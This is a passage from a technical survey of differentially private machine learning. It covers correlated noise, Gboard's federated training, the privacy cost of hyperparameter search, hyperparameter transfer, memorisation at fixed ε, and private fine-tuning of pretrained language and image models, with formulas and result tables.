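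The gains on MNLI are much larger, but the baseline is weak. In the DiSK experiments, RoBERTa reached 80.7% on MNLI at ε = 1 with ordinary independent noise, well above every private result here at ε = 8. The fine-tuning methods may differ, but a 9-point gain over a weak baseline doesn't show that correlated noise would improve a well-tuned one. Gu and colleagues also could reproduce BandMF's published CIFAR-10 accuracy only by tuning it on the test set.

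Dong and Ganesh fine-tuned a small language model on abstracts of scientific papers, protecting all of each author's papers together. DP-SGD had the lowest loss at ε = 1, but BandMF with b-min-sep sampling did better from ε = 2 upwards. Without random sampling, BandMF failed to train at ε = 2 and below. They tried only matrices with at least two bands. A single band gives DP-SGD, so a search that includes it should never do worse than DP-SGD, apart from the overhead of tuning.

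When ε is around 1 or lower and random sampling is possible, plain DP-SGD is therefore about as good as methods whose noise partly cancels between steps. Dong and Ganesh's theory suggests that this is because, when the noise is very large, random sampling gives nearly the same privacy as using the full dataset at every step, and independent noise is then close to the best choice. The boundary is not exact. On CIFAR-10, with small batches of 128 and ten epochs, Kalinin and colleagues found that DP-λCGD was more accurate than DP-SGD at every budget they tested, down to ε = 0.25.

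### When lower error does not improve accuracy

Most of these methods choose the C with the lowest RMSE, but that C often doesn't give the most accurate model. When Kalinin and colleagues varied only λ, the best λ was consistently smaller than the one with the lowest RMSE, even when the RMSE accounted for random sampling. The value of 1/(1 − λ) was typically two to four times smaller. For example, if λ = 0.9 gives the lowest RMSE, the most accurate model is likely to come from a λ between 0.6 and 0.8. The best λ also depended on the task, and was much lower for an image network on CIFAR-10 than for a language model on film reviews. The λ with the lowest RMSE still gave most of the benefit when the RMSE accounted for random sampling.

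Curvature probably explains part of this mismatch, because it makes earlier noise fade on its own and so leaves less to cancel. The optimiser also matters, because privacy noise already disrupts Adam's scaling and correlated noise makes each gradient noisier. In the example with λ = 0.9, the noise variance at each step is 9.5 times that of DP-SGD, which disrupts the scaling more even though the running total is more accurate.

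McKenna and Ganesh's results support this explanation. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on medical abstracts, using a version of Adam that averages the noisy gradients before squaring them. Across five sampling and noise methods, the training loss was almost exactly linear in RMSE (R² = 0.995). The relationship was weaker with standard Adam. With a suitable optimiser, RMSE is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between methods, but λ or the number of bands is still worth tuning.

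### Gboard

The largest known use of correlated noise is in Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. Google trains Gboard's models, such as next-word predictors, by federated learning. In the original system, each phone computed an update from its own user's typing, and a server combined the updates from many phones.

Random sampling is impractical in this setting. Amplification requires each user to enter each batch with a known probability, but the server can only use phones that are available, and availability changes with the time of day. DP-FTRL needs no random sampling, so it is practical when participation is unpredictable (*Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD*, 2026). Its guarantee depends only on how often a phone contributes and how far apart those contributions are.

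*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes how Google enforced these limits. A phone could contribute only once in a set waiting period, such as 144 hours. The team used the times when training rounds finished to calculate the most times one phone could have contributed and the shortest possible gap between its contributions. These two numbers and the noise settings determined the privacy guarantee. The waiting period needed careful tuning, because a longer one improves privacy but leaves fewer phones available for each round.

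In Google's new system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it before training starts. Only approved programs with public code can decrypt it, and they run inside protected hardware on the server. Training no longer has to wait for phones to become available, so the server can use every phone's data equally often and space the uses as far apart as possible. It then derives a BLT for that spacing. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard models now train faster and are more accurate at a smaller ε. The system also relies on the hardware's security, which has known weaknesses that the differential privacy guarantee does not cover.

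## Choosing hyperparameters without spending too much privacy

DP-SGD already requires choosing a learning rate, clipping norm, batch size and number of steps, and correlated noise adds settings such as λ or the number of bands. Most researchers choose these hyperparameters by training many models on the private data and keeping the best, but the ε in most papers covers only the last run.

### Why picking the best run leaks information

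In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) show with a small example that the choice of hyperparameter alone can reveal whether certain records were in the training data. They trained a linear classifier on 40 points and tuned its penalty for misclassified points without any privacy protection. On the original data, raising the penalty lowered accuracy. After they added eight outliers to one class, the best penalty was about 8. Someone who sees only the chosen penalty can therefore tell whether the outliers were included.

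Making every run private limits the leak but doesn't remove it. Suppose each run has ε = 1 and δ = 0, and scores badly with probability 0.5 on one dataset and 0.18 on its neighbour. The best of ten runs scores badly only if all ten do, which has probability 0.5¹⁰ on one dataset and 0.18¹⁰ on the other. These probabilities differ by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000, so picking the best of ten runs has an ε of 10, the sum of the ε values of all ten runs.

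Sander and colleagues acknowledge that each run should in theory count towards the privacy budget. They leave the search out of the budget because researchers commonly assume that hyperparameters carry too little information to matter. This is plausible if one picks from a short list and then trains again, since a choice among 25 settings reveals less than five bits, but it is not guaranteed. Researchers also have a practical reason to leave the search out. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization* that researchers often need hundreds of trials, and that counting them all towards the budget would destroy the model's accuracy.

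Skipping the hyperparameter search is also risky. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that one private method reached 58% to 62% accuracy at ε = 10 with many combinations of settings, but less than 10% with some others.

### How the settings interact

A search needs fewer runs if it takes into account how the settings depend on one another. By minimising their error bound for DP-SGD, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found that when privacy noise dominates, the best learning rate is proportional to

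εN / (CT).

This rule keeps the total noise in the parameters constant. Over T steps, the noise in each parameter has standard deviation η·(σC/B)·√T. Since σ/B is proportional to √T/(Nε), the total is proportional to ηCT/(Nε). Doubling either the clipping norm or the number of steps therefore halves the best learning rate, while doubling ε or the dataset size doubles it. The batch size matters only when it is small, because the extra noise in small batches requires a lower learning rate.

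A full grid search over learning rates and clipping norms tests many nearly equivalent combinations. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022) recommends finding the smallest clipping norm that keeps accuracy close to that of the non-private model, then setting σ for the desired ε. It warns that this procedure is not private. Fixing a small clipping norm in advance, as in the comparison with automatic clipping, avoids the extra runs needed to search for one.

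*The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2022) found that adaptive optimisers such as DP-Adam, which need less retuning, have a significant advantage when tuning counts towards the privacy budget.

### Drawing the number of runs at random

Liu and Talwar found a much cheaper way to pick the best run in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018), and Papernot and Steinke extended it to Rényi differential privacy. It works as follows:

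1. Fix a list of candidate settings and a probability distribution for the number of runs K.
2. Draw K at random.
3. For each run, pick settings from the list at random, train a model with DP-SGD and score it, ideally on separate data.
4. Release the best model and its settings. Keep the other models, their scores and K secret.

Suppose that K in the example above follows a geometric distribution with a mean of ten. The best run then scores badly with probability 0.091 on one dataset and 0.022 on the other. These probabilities differ by a factor of 4 instead of 22,000. A bad result now most likely occurs when K is only one or two, so it reveals little more than a single run would.

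When δ = 0, the total cost is at most 3ε for the geometric distribution, however large the mean. Papernot and Steinke lowered this to 2ε with the logarithmic distribution, which favours small K more strongly. For DP-SGD they give a bound in terms of Rényi divergence. If one run has divergence ρα at every order α, the whole search has, at large enough α, a divergence of at most

ρ(α − 1) + ln(m)/(α − 1) + 2√(ρ·ln(1/γ)),

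where m is the mean number of runs and γ is the parameter of the logarithmic distribution that gives this mean. With ρ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a single run has ε = 2.1. The bound then gives these values for a search:

| Runs | ε with a random number of runs (mean) | ε with a fixed number of runs, all counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 32 |

The drawback of this saving is that, with the logarithmic distribution and a mean of ten runs, there is a 27% chance that the search consists of a single run. A Poisson distribution with the same mean almost never produces a single-run search, and its privacy loss still grows only with the logarithm of the mean. In 500 repeated searches for a learning rate on MNIST, the Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given total ε. Papernot and Steinke conclude that tuning may double or even triple ε.

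For short searches, counting every run can work just as well. Ponomareva and colleagues note that, when the noise is high enough, the total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of trials, which is below 3 for up to eight trials. Counting every run also lets the search try each candidate once and use earlier results to choose later ones. *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* found that counting every run with ordinary composition beat the more advanced tools in many settings, though its main comparison was with Liu and Talwar's original method.

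### Tighter bounds and smaller searches

Later work has tightened the bounds. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) uses the full curve of ε against δ for each run, which allows about three times as many candidate models as the Rényi bound. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) shows that the general bound is exact for some algorithms but loose for DP-SGD, where even the strongest attacker tested learned noticeably less than the bound allows.

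*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) covers searches over candidate models with different values of ε. The total ε of the search is roughly twice that of the released model, so a search that releases an ε = 1 model has a total ε of about 2, even if it also considered models with ε = 4. The drawback is that the total ε is not known until the search ends.

*Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) reduces the privacy loss from tuning by running the search on a random tenth of the data. Most records are not used in the search, and random selection amplifies privacy for the rest. The final run keeps the same clipping norm, σ, sampling rate and number of steps, so a batch of 128 in the search becomes 1,280 on the full dataset. The learning rate is also multiplied by ten, because the formula above makes the best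 learning rate proportional to the dataset size N. With DP-Adam, leaving the learning rate unchanged worked better.

With an average of 15 trials, ordinary random search needs six times as many gradient computations as this method. Koskela and Kulkarni also report a better tradeoff between accuracy and total ε on four standard datasets. However, the models were small, and on CIFAR-10 they trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on CIFAR-100.

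### Scaling up from cheap trials

Panda and colleagues run trials on the private data at a much smaller ε than the final run, then scale the best settings up linearly to the final run's ε. They combine several hyperparameters into one quantity, so there is less to search. The linear rule may work because the best value of ηT in the formula above is proportional to ε.

Hyperparameter trials at a small ε add little to the total privacy loss. With Gaussian noise, the squares of small ε values roughly add up, so ten trials at a tenth of the final ε multiply the total ε by about √(1 + 10 × 0.01), an increase of about 5%. But at a very small ε, all the models may perform so poorly that the best settings are hard to identify.

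Bu and Liu (2025), in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, try to avoid hyperparameter search. They set the learning rate automatically during training and combine this with automatic clipping, so a single run can replace a grid of runs.

### Transfer from small models to large ones

A search also takes less computation if it uses a small model. In ordinary training, maximal update parametrization (μP) adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate to its width, the number of units it has. The best learning rate for a narrow network then also works for a wide one.

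*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows why this fails with DP-SGD. The noise in a layer's update is a random matrix, and the maximum factor by which it can stretch an input grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the maximum length of the clipped gradient stays fixed. A learning rate low enough to control the noise in a wide layer therefore makes the useful part of the update too small.

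Their method, DP-μP, has two conditions. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, the learning rate must be proportional to

√(m/n) / [(σ/B)(√n + √m)] for DP-SGD, and √(m/n) / (√n + √m) for DP-Adam.

The small and large models must also have the same value of σ(√n + √m)/(B·C_l), where C_l is the layer's clipping norm. This keeps the ratio of noise to useful gradient equal, so the small model has to train with more noise.

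Wang and colleagues give an example with a five-layer network for CIFAR-10, whose hidden layers have 128 units in the small version and 8,192 in the large one:

1. For ε = 2, batches of 500 and ten epochs, the accountant gives σ ≈ 1 for the large model.
2. The small model uses the same clipping norm in every layer. Matching the noise ratios then gives it σ ≈ 6.9 and gives the large model clipping norms of 0.14 for the first layer, 0.52 for the middle three and 0.42 for the last.
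3. Suppose the best learning rate for the small model is 1. The large model's layers then get learning rates of 25.3, 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.13.

To measure how well the rule works, they searched for the best learning rate at six widths from 256 to 8,192, with five runs each. A perfect rule would leave it unchanged. The accuracies are for the widest network:

| Optimiser | Change in best learning rate, usual scaling | Change with DP-μP | Accuracy, usual scaling | Accuracy, DP-μP |
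|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 5.7 times lower | 1.6 times higher | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| DP-Adam | 5.1 times lower | 1.8 times higher | 41.1% | 41.8% |
| DP-Muon | not given | 1.3 times lower | not given | 40.8% |

The remaining error is small enough that a learning rate tuned on the small network should be reasonable for the large one. But both methods were tuned at the largest width for the accuracy comparison, so that comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a transferred learning rate loses. These networks are also far less accurate than the best private models, which exceed 60% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε.

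The DP-μP experiments also included GPT-2 models with 76 million, 227 million and 788 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The learning rates ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and a run took 11 minutes with the smallest model and 30 with the largest. DP-μP doesn't yet cover changes in depth. It also assumes that noise dominates, which may not hold with very large batches.

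The stated ε = 2 again excludes the search, which Wang and colleagues assume is either private or uses public data. The extra noise in the small model keeps the search's ε low. By Sander and colleagues' approximation, one trial with σ = 6.9 in the example has an ε of about 0.2, and ten trials together have about 0.7. Adding this to the final run's ε of 2 gives at most 2.7, and a joint calculation would give less.

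### The accuracy cost of paying for the search

Combining these privacy costs with measured accuracies gives a rough estimate of what honest accounting costs. Suppose the total budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8. If the search doubles or triples the cost of a run, each run can use only ε = 4 or 2.7. The table applies this to the two methods that Bao and Bindschaedler compared, with values between their measured points interpolated:

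| Search | ε per final run | Wide-ResNet with augmentation multiplicity | Scattering features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 8 | 78.7% | 72.4% |
| Ten trials at a tenth of the final ε | 7.6 | about 78% | about 72% |
| Doubles the cost | 4 | 69.5% | 69.7% |
| Triples the cost | 2.7 | about 66% | about 68% |

A standard private search would thus lower the Wide-ResNet's accuracy by 9 to 13 points and the scattering model's by 3 to 4, enough to reverse their ranking. Trials that use little privacy budget would lower accuracy by less than a point if they found equally good settings. Fine-tuning is less sensitive to ε. In the DiSK experiments, RoBERTa lost only 2.8 points on MNLI when ε fell from 6.7 to 1, so cutting ε to a half or a third to make room for a search would lower accuracy by one to two points.

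### Same ε, different memorisation

Hyperparameters can also change how much a model memorises even when ε stays the same. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and Llama 2 on profiles of fictional authors. They varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted σ to keep ε fixed. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in loss over the pretrained model.

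The email test measured how short a prompt could be and still make the model produce a secret such as a phone number. The profile test checked whether the model could name the genre each author writes in. At ε = 8, some versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 named the correct genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for very few.

This doesn't violate differential privacy, because ε is only an upper limit. The training set in this test also contained several paraphrases of each profile, so the formal protection for an author's genre was much weaker than ε = 8.

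Raising the batch size, the number of steps or the learning rate alone increased memorisation. On the emails, raising the learning rate had about four times the effect of raising the batch size by the same percentage, and raising the number of steps had about three times the effect. These changes also usually improve accuracy at a fixed ε, so some of the gain from tuning comes with more leakage. But across all the models Hu and colleagues kept, memorisation and performance were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so it is often possible to find a model that performs about as well and memorises less.

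They propose a way to choose hyperparameters without measuring memorisation. Among settings with the same product of batch size, steps and learning rate, they keep those with the lowest learning rate. If the learning rate and total computation are also equal, they keep the largest batch. They then discard any setting if another is no higher in batch size, steps or learning rate and is lower in at least one. If several models remain, they pick the worst-performing one that still meets the required standard. In their tests, this gave much less memorisation than picking the best-performing model. Large batches with fewer steps therefore look like a good choice for both accuracy and leakage when computation is fixed.

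Comparing two training methods at the same ε can mislead if one method had a longer hyperparameter search or ended up with a higher learning rate. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of trials, counts those trials in ε, and reports memorisation alongside accuracy. Memorisation needs to be measured separately because Hu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.13) between it and the ε estimated by attacking the finished model.

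## Pretraining on public data and fine-tuning on private data

Starting from a model pretrained on public data can raise accuracy by tens of points at a fixed ε, compared with a few points for most of the methods described so far. Rehn and colleagues call private fine-tuning of pretrained models the current state of the art for training large models under privacy constraints.

The procedure has two stages:

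1. Train a model on public data in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise, or download one that someone else has trained.
2. Replace its last layer if the new task needs different outputs, then continue training on the private data with DP-SGD.

The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The pretrained weights are a fixed starting point, just as random weights would be, and the accountant computes ε from the fine-tuning steps alone. If the model memorised a phone number from a web page during pretraining, it may still reproduce that number after fine-tuning at ε = 1. For a record in both datasets, the guarantee limits only the additional leakage from fine-tuning.

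A model pretrained with differential privacy, such as VaultGemma, has a privacy guarantee for both pretraining and private fine-tuning. A text that filled one pretraining sequence at ε = 2 and one fine-tuning example at ε = 5 has a total ε of at most 7.

### How much pretraining helps

Bao and Bindschaedler trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds for each setting, both from random weights and from a model pretrained on ImageNet. These are the mean accuracies:

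| Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Wide-ResNet) | 42.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% | 77.6% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet (ViT) | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |

At ε = 1, private training lowers accuracy by 35 points when training from scratch and by half a point after pretraining. But pretraining does not explain the whole difference, because the two rows are for different networks. The vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, is much larger than the Wide-ResNet. The runs from scratch also have low accuracy for a Wide-ResNet, since the same kind of network reached 52.8% at ε = 1 in the retests described earlier.

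Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their table-to-text experiments. They trained the same GPT-2 network from pretrained weights and from random weights, with these BLEU scores:

| Starting point | No privacy | ε = 8 | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 69.5 | 63.2 | 6.3 |
| Random weights | 65.7 | 24.2 | 41.5 |
| Gain from pretraining | 3.7 | 38.9 | |

Pretraining improves accuracy ten times as much in private training as in non-private training. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, take this as a sign that pretraining does more than the usual transfer of knowledge from one task to another. The three main explanations for the larger gain are compatible with one another.

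### A better starting region

The loss of a neural network has many valleys, or basins, and some are deeper than others. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that training must first reach a basin and then descend to its lowest point. The gradients that point towards a good basin may be small, so privacy noise can easily send the model into a worse one. Training on public data lets the model reach a basin without this noise.

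They prove that this can happen by constructing a loss with two groups of parameters. The first group has p⁴ parameters, and the second has p parameters that affect the loss only once the first group is in the right region. There are p public examples and p² private ones, with ε = 1. Learning either group amounts to estimating an average. Ignoring constants, estimating d numbers from n examples leaves an error of 1/n without privacy and d/(ε²n²) + 1/n with it. The errors are then:

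- With private data alone, the first group has an error of about p⁴/(p²)² = 1, however large p is.
- With public data alone, the first group has an error of only 1/p. But the loss gives the second group a weight of p, so its error counts as p × 1/p = 1.
- With public data for the first group and private data for the second, the errors are 1/p and p × (p/p⁴ + 1/p²), which is also about 1/p.

For p = 100, using either dataset alone gives an error of about 1, while using both reduces it to about 0.01. This holds even if the public data come from a different distribution and contain no information about the second group.

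The theorem shows that a little public data can replace a lot of private data, though p⁵ private examples would also be enough. It does not show that real networks have such a loss. A version of it also holds for a bowl-shaped loss with bounded parameters, so the argument does not need separate basins.

Ganesh and colleagues tested the idea more directly in experiments. They treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and split 200 epochs of public training between before and after private training. Accuracy was highest when all 200 epochs came before, though the benefit levelled off after about 100. This result is weak evidence on its own, because public training at the end may overwrite what the model learned from the private images.

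A second experiment avoids that problem by using only private data. It lowered the noise in either the first epoch or the last, with the same total ε in both cases. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with lower noise in the first epoch and 52.0% with lower noise in the last. The advantage was 1.6 points at ε = 3 and 0.4 points at ε = 1, where it was about as large as the variation between runs. Early steps seem more sensitive to noise, but the effect is far smaller than the gain from pretraining.

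Ganesh and colleagues also trained three speech recognition models and measured the loss at points between them. A model pretrained on 10% of the recordings and privately fine-tuned on the rest, at ε = 9.8, was in the same basin as a model trained without privacy. A model trained privately from scratch was in another basin, separated by a region of higher loss. But there is often similarly high loss between two non-private networks trained from different random weights, even when both work well, so this result doesn't prove that noise caused the private model to end up in a worse basin.

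Private fine-tuning may benefit from starting where the loss is flat as well as low. If the loss along one direction is ½μθ², noise of standard deviation s around the minimum raises it by ½μs² on average, so halving the curvature μ halves the increase. *DPAdapter* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pretrains models to tolerate small changes in their parameters, which raised the average accuracy of several private training methods from 72.9% to 77.1% at ε = 4.

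### Noise in directions that hardly matter

A pretrained model may need to change in only a few directions to learn a new task. Noise in the other directions then does little harm.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) provides a test, because it restricts training to a small number of directions. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + LR,

where W₀ has a rows and b columns, L is an a × r matrix, R is an r × b matrix, and the rank r is small. DP-SGD clips the gradients of L and R and adds noise only to those. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 entries, while L and R together have 32,768 at rank 16. The product LR starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained model.

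Li and colleagues compared LoRA with other ways of fine-tuning GPT-2 on the same table-to-text task at ε = 8:

| What DP-SGD trains | Trained parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 125 million | 63.2 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.15 million | 63.4 |
| Prefix tuning (learned vectors placed before the text) | 10 million | 49.3 |
| The top two blocks of layers | about 14 million | 26.9 |

At the same σ, C and batch size, fine-tuning all weights adds a noise vector about √(125/0.15), or 29, times as long as LoRA's. The two methods score nearly the same, so most of the extra noise must be harmless. Prefix tuning and fine-tuning only the top two blocks add noise to far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but score much worse, so the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to accuracy.

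Larger pretrained models also lose less to privacy, which would be surprising if the noise were equally harmful in every direction. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured this at ε of about 6.7. MNLI scores are accuracies, and DART, another table-to-text task, uses BLEU:

| Model | Task | Private | No privacy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
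| RoBERTa-Base | MNLI | 83.5 | 87.6 | 4.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | MNLI | 87.8 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-Medium | DART | 42.0 | 47.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2-Large | DART | 43.1 | 47.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2-XL | DART | 43.8 | 48.1 | 4.3 |

Yu and colleagues trained only small added modules, which limits how fast the noise grows with model size. Li and colleagues trained every weight and still found that larger models did better. They tuned the hyperparameters on the smallest model of each type, so the search did not favour the large ones. For training from scratch with a fixed compute budget, however, McKenna and colleagues found that private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones.

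Earlier non-private work found that fine-tuning in a small number of randomly chosen directions recovers most of the accuracy, and that larger models need fewer directions. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may explain their own results, but they did not test it with differentially private training.

### Features that make the task nearly linear

Pretraining may also complete most of the learning by producing useful features, the inputs to the last layer. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using these features, the private stage only needs to train that classifier, which is a convex problem with few parameters that DP-SGD handles well.

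Image classification provides good evidence for this. Tramèr and Boneh reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 using ImageNet features learned without labels, according to Bao and Bindschaedler's survey. A linear classifier on their fixed wavelet filters reached only 67.0% at ε = 3. Neither approach learns features from private data, so the difference comes mostly from feature quality.

For text, Li and colleagues made the private task more like pretraining. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, so to classify a film review, they appended "It is" and a blank, then compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". This avoids adding a new last layer with random weights. At ε = 3, the change raised RoBERTa-Base's accuracy from 86.1% to 91.9% on SST-2 and from 84.6% to 87.4% on QNLI, but made no difference on MNLI.

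This explanation does not fully account for the poor result for the top two blocks of GPT-2. Generating text from tables seems to require changes deeper in the network, even if those changes lie in few directions.

### Private fine-tuning of language models

Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020), in *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, showed early on that a public base model makes private language modelling feasible. A year later, two groups brought large pretrained models close to non-private accuracy. These are their results for RoBERTa-Large, where QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing:

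| Method | ε | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all weights | 3 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| Li and colleagues, all weights | 8 | 87.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, 0.94% of the weights | 6.7 | 87.8% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 90.2% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The two methods have nearly the same privacy budget in the middle rows, because Li and colleagues' ε = 8 runs have an ε between 6.7 and 7.2 under a tighter accountant. Yu and colleagues' average is 90.3%, about 3 points below ordinary fine-tuning. The best earlier private average on these tasks was 83.9% at ε = 8.

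That earlier work had found that privately fine-tuning all the weights did much worse than adding noise to a low-rank version of the gradient. Li and colleagues traced the poor result to a bug in its mixed-precision code, which uses shorter numbers to save time. Once they fixed the bug, fine-tuning all the weights did about as well in that code as in their own, so some of the early evidence that private fine-tuning needs few parameters came from the bug.

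Open-ended text is harder to score, so Li and colleagues also asked people to rate chatbot replies on a five-point scale. A private model at ε = 8 averaged 3.09, compared with 3.26 for the same model trained without privacy and 3.74 for replies written by people. The two models' uncertainty intervals overlapped.

More recently, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models reveal their private data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, they used LoRA to fine-tune versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and VaultGemma with one or two billion parameters. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training data, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

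Without privacy, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 revealed at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times. Clipping without noise raised the number of repetitions needed, but both models still revealed at least half of the secrets that appeared 50 times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any secrets. This was much better protection than the formal guarantee, which for a secret with 50 copies weakens to an ε of up to 250, or no protection. However, only 80 secrets appeared 50 times, so the true rate at which any one model reveals such secrets could be as high as about 4%.

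Some models lost more accuracy than others. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in both private and non-private runs, which keeps the comparison of leakage fair. But batches of 64 are very small for private training, so better settings would probably reduce the accuracy loss. They might also increase memorisation, which rose when Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

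### Private fine-tuning of image models

On ImageNet, De and colleagues reached 83.8% accuracy at ε = 0.5 in 2022 by fine-tuning a pretrained model. The best result from training from scratch is 39.2%, at ε = 8. Bao and Bindschaedler also list a 2022 result by Harsh Mehta and colleagues, who reached 81.7% at ε = 4 after pretraining on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. Mehta and colleagues found that more pretraining data, larger models and larger batches all helped.

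CIFAR-10 is now almost solved for private fine-tuning. Bao and Bindschaedler accidentally set a record of 97.3% accuracy at ε = 1 while testing a clipping method. The record came from their baseline, which used ordinary clipping, a strong pretrained ViT and some tuning, and trained for only two epochs. They argue that such a result is not a meaningful advance in private training. The 500-run mean of 97.8% has since passed it, and is so close to the non-private 98.3% that CIFAR-10 is no longer very useful for comparing fine-tuning methods.

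CIFAR-10 is also an easy case because its everyday objects resemble those in ImageNet. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* that the benefit of pretraining depends on how relevant the public data are to the private task. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* therefore recommends testing on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and reporting results separately for each pretraining dataset.

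It also recommends comparing private fine-tuning with zero-shot classification, which uses no private data and so has ε = 0. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify a photograph by matching it to the names of the classes. If a privately fine-tuned model is no more accurate than a zero-shot model, training on the private data has not improved accuracy.

### Choosing which parameters to train

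Training all the weights is simplest, but it requires a separate copy of the whole model for every task. With LoRA, an organisation can keep one copy of the pretrained model and store a small correction for each task. Adapters also allow the pretrained model to be shared, because only the small new layers inserted into the network differ between tasks. An adapter compresses its input to a few numbers, applies an activation function, expands the result and adds it back to the input.

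Another option is to train only the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. Bu and colleagues' DP-BiTFiT does this and changes about 0.1% of the parameters. Clipping also takes less computation and memory, because a bias's gradient is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, summed over the tokens, and can be computed without the layer's inputs.

The smallest option is usually to train the last layer alone. The ViT in Bao and Bindschaedler's experiments gives its last layer 768 features. For ten classes, that layer has 768 × 10 weights and 10 biases. If s is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient, the choices compare as follows:

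| What DP-SGD trains | Noisy parameters | Length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | about 86 million | 9,300s |
| LoRA at rank 16 on two matrices per block, plus the last layer | about 600,000 | 770s |
| Biases, plus the last layer | about 110,000 | 330s |
| Last layer | 7,690 | 88s |

The last layer grows with the number of classes and has about 305,000 parameters for 397 classes. Because training this layer alone is a convex problem, other private methods also apply, such as objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the loss instead of adding noise to every gradient.

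Fine-tuning the whole network can damage the pretrained features, as Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024) found both theoretically and experimentally in *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-tuning with Langevin diffusion*. This happens because the new last layer starts with random weights. The gradient reaches the features through those weights, so the first steps adjust good features to suit an arbitrary classifier.

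Ke and colleagues prove that training the last layer first and then the whole network reduces this damage. The two phases share the privacy budget, so a longer first phase leaves less for the second. Mehta and colleagues use a simpler safeguard. They start the last layer at zero, so the features receive no gradient at the first step and only the last layer changes.

Bao and Bindschaedler found less support for more elaborate choices of which weights to train. An earlier paper reported that training the first and last layers beat training the whole network by 3.2 points. In their retest on six datasets, this beat training the last layer alone on only one, by a negligible 0.02 points. Another method trains the normalisation layers and the 1% of convolution weights with the largest values. It beat full fine-tuning on the datasets in its original paper, but in the retest, training randomly chosen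 weights often worked as well.

### Six image datasets compared

Bao and Bindschaedler used the same ImageNet-pretrained ViT for all six datasets and trained for five epochs. The budget appears to be ε = 1, because the whole-model accuracy on CIFAR-10 matches the mean of the 500 runs at that ε. The last column gives the difference between private last-layer training and non-private training:

| Dataset | Training images per class | Whole model | Last layer | No privacy | Gap (points) |
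|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.3% | 2.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 2,160 | 95.8% | 94.1% | 98.7% | 4.6 |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | about 1,300 | 72.3% | 67.8% | 90.6% | 22.8 |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | about 95 | 30.6% | 80.7% | 95.6% | 14.9 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | about 220 | 43.5% | 67.9% | 84.5% | 16.6 |
| Oxford Pet (cat and dog breeds) | about 100 | 34.8% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 19.0 |

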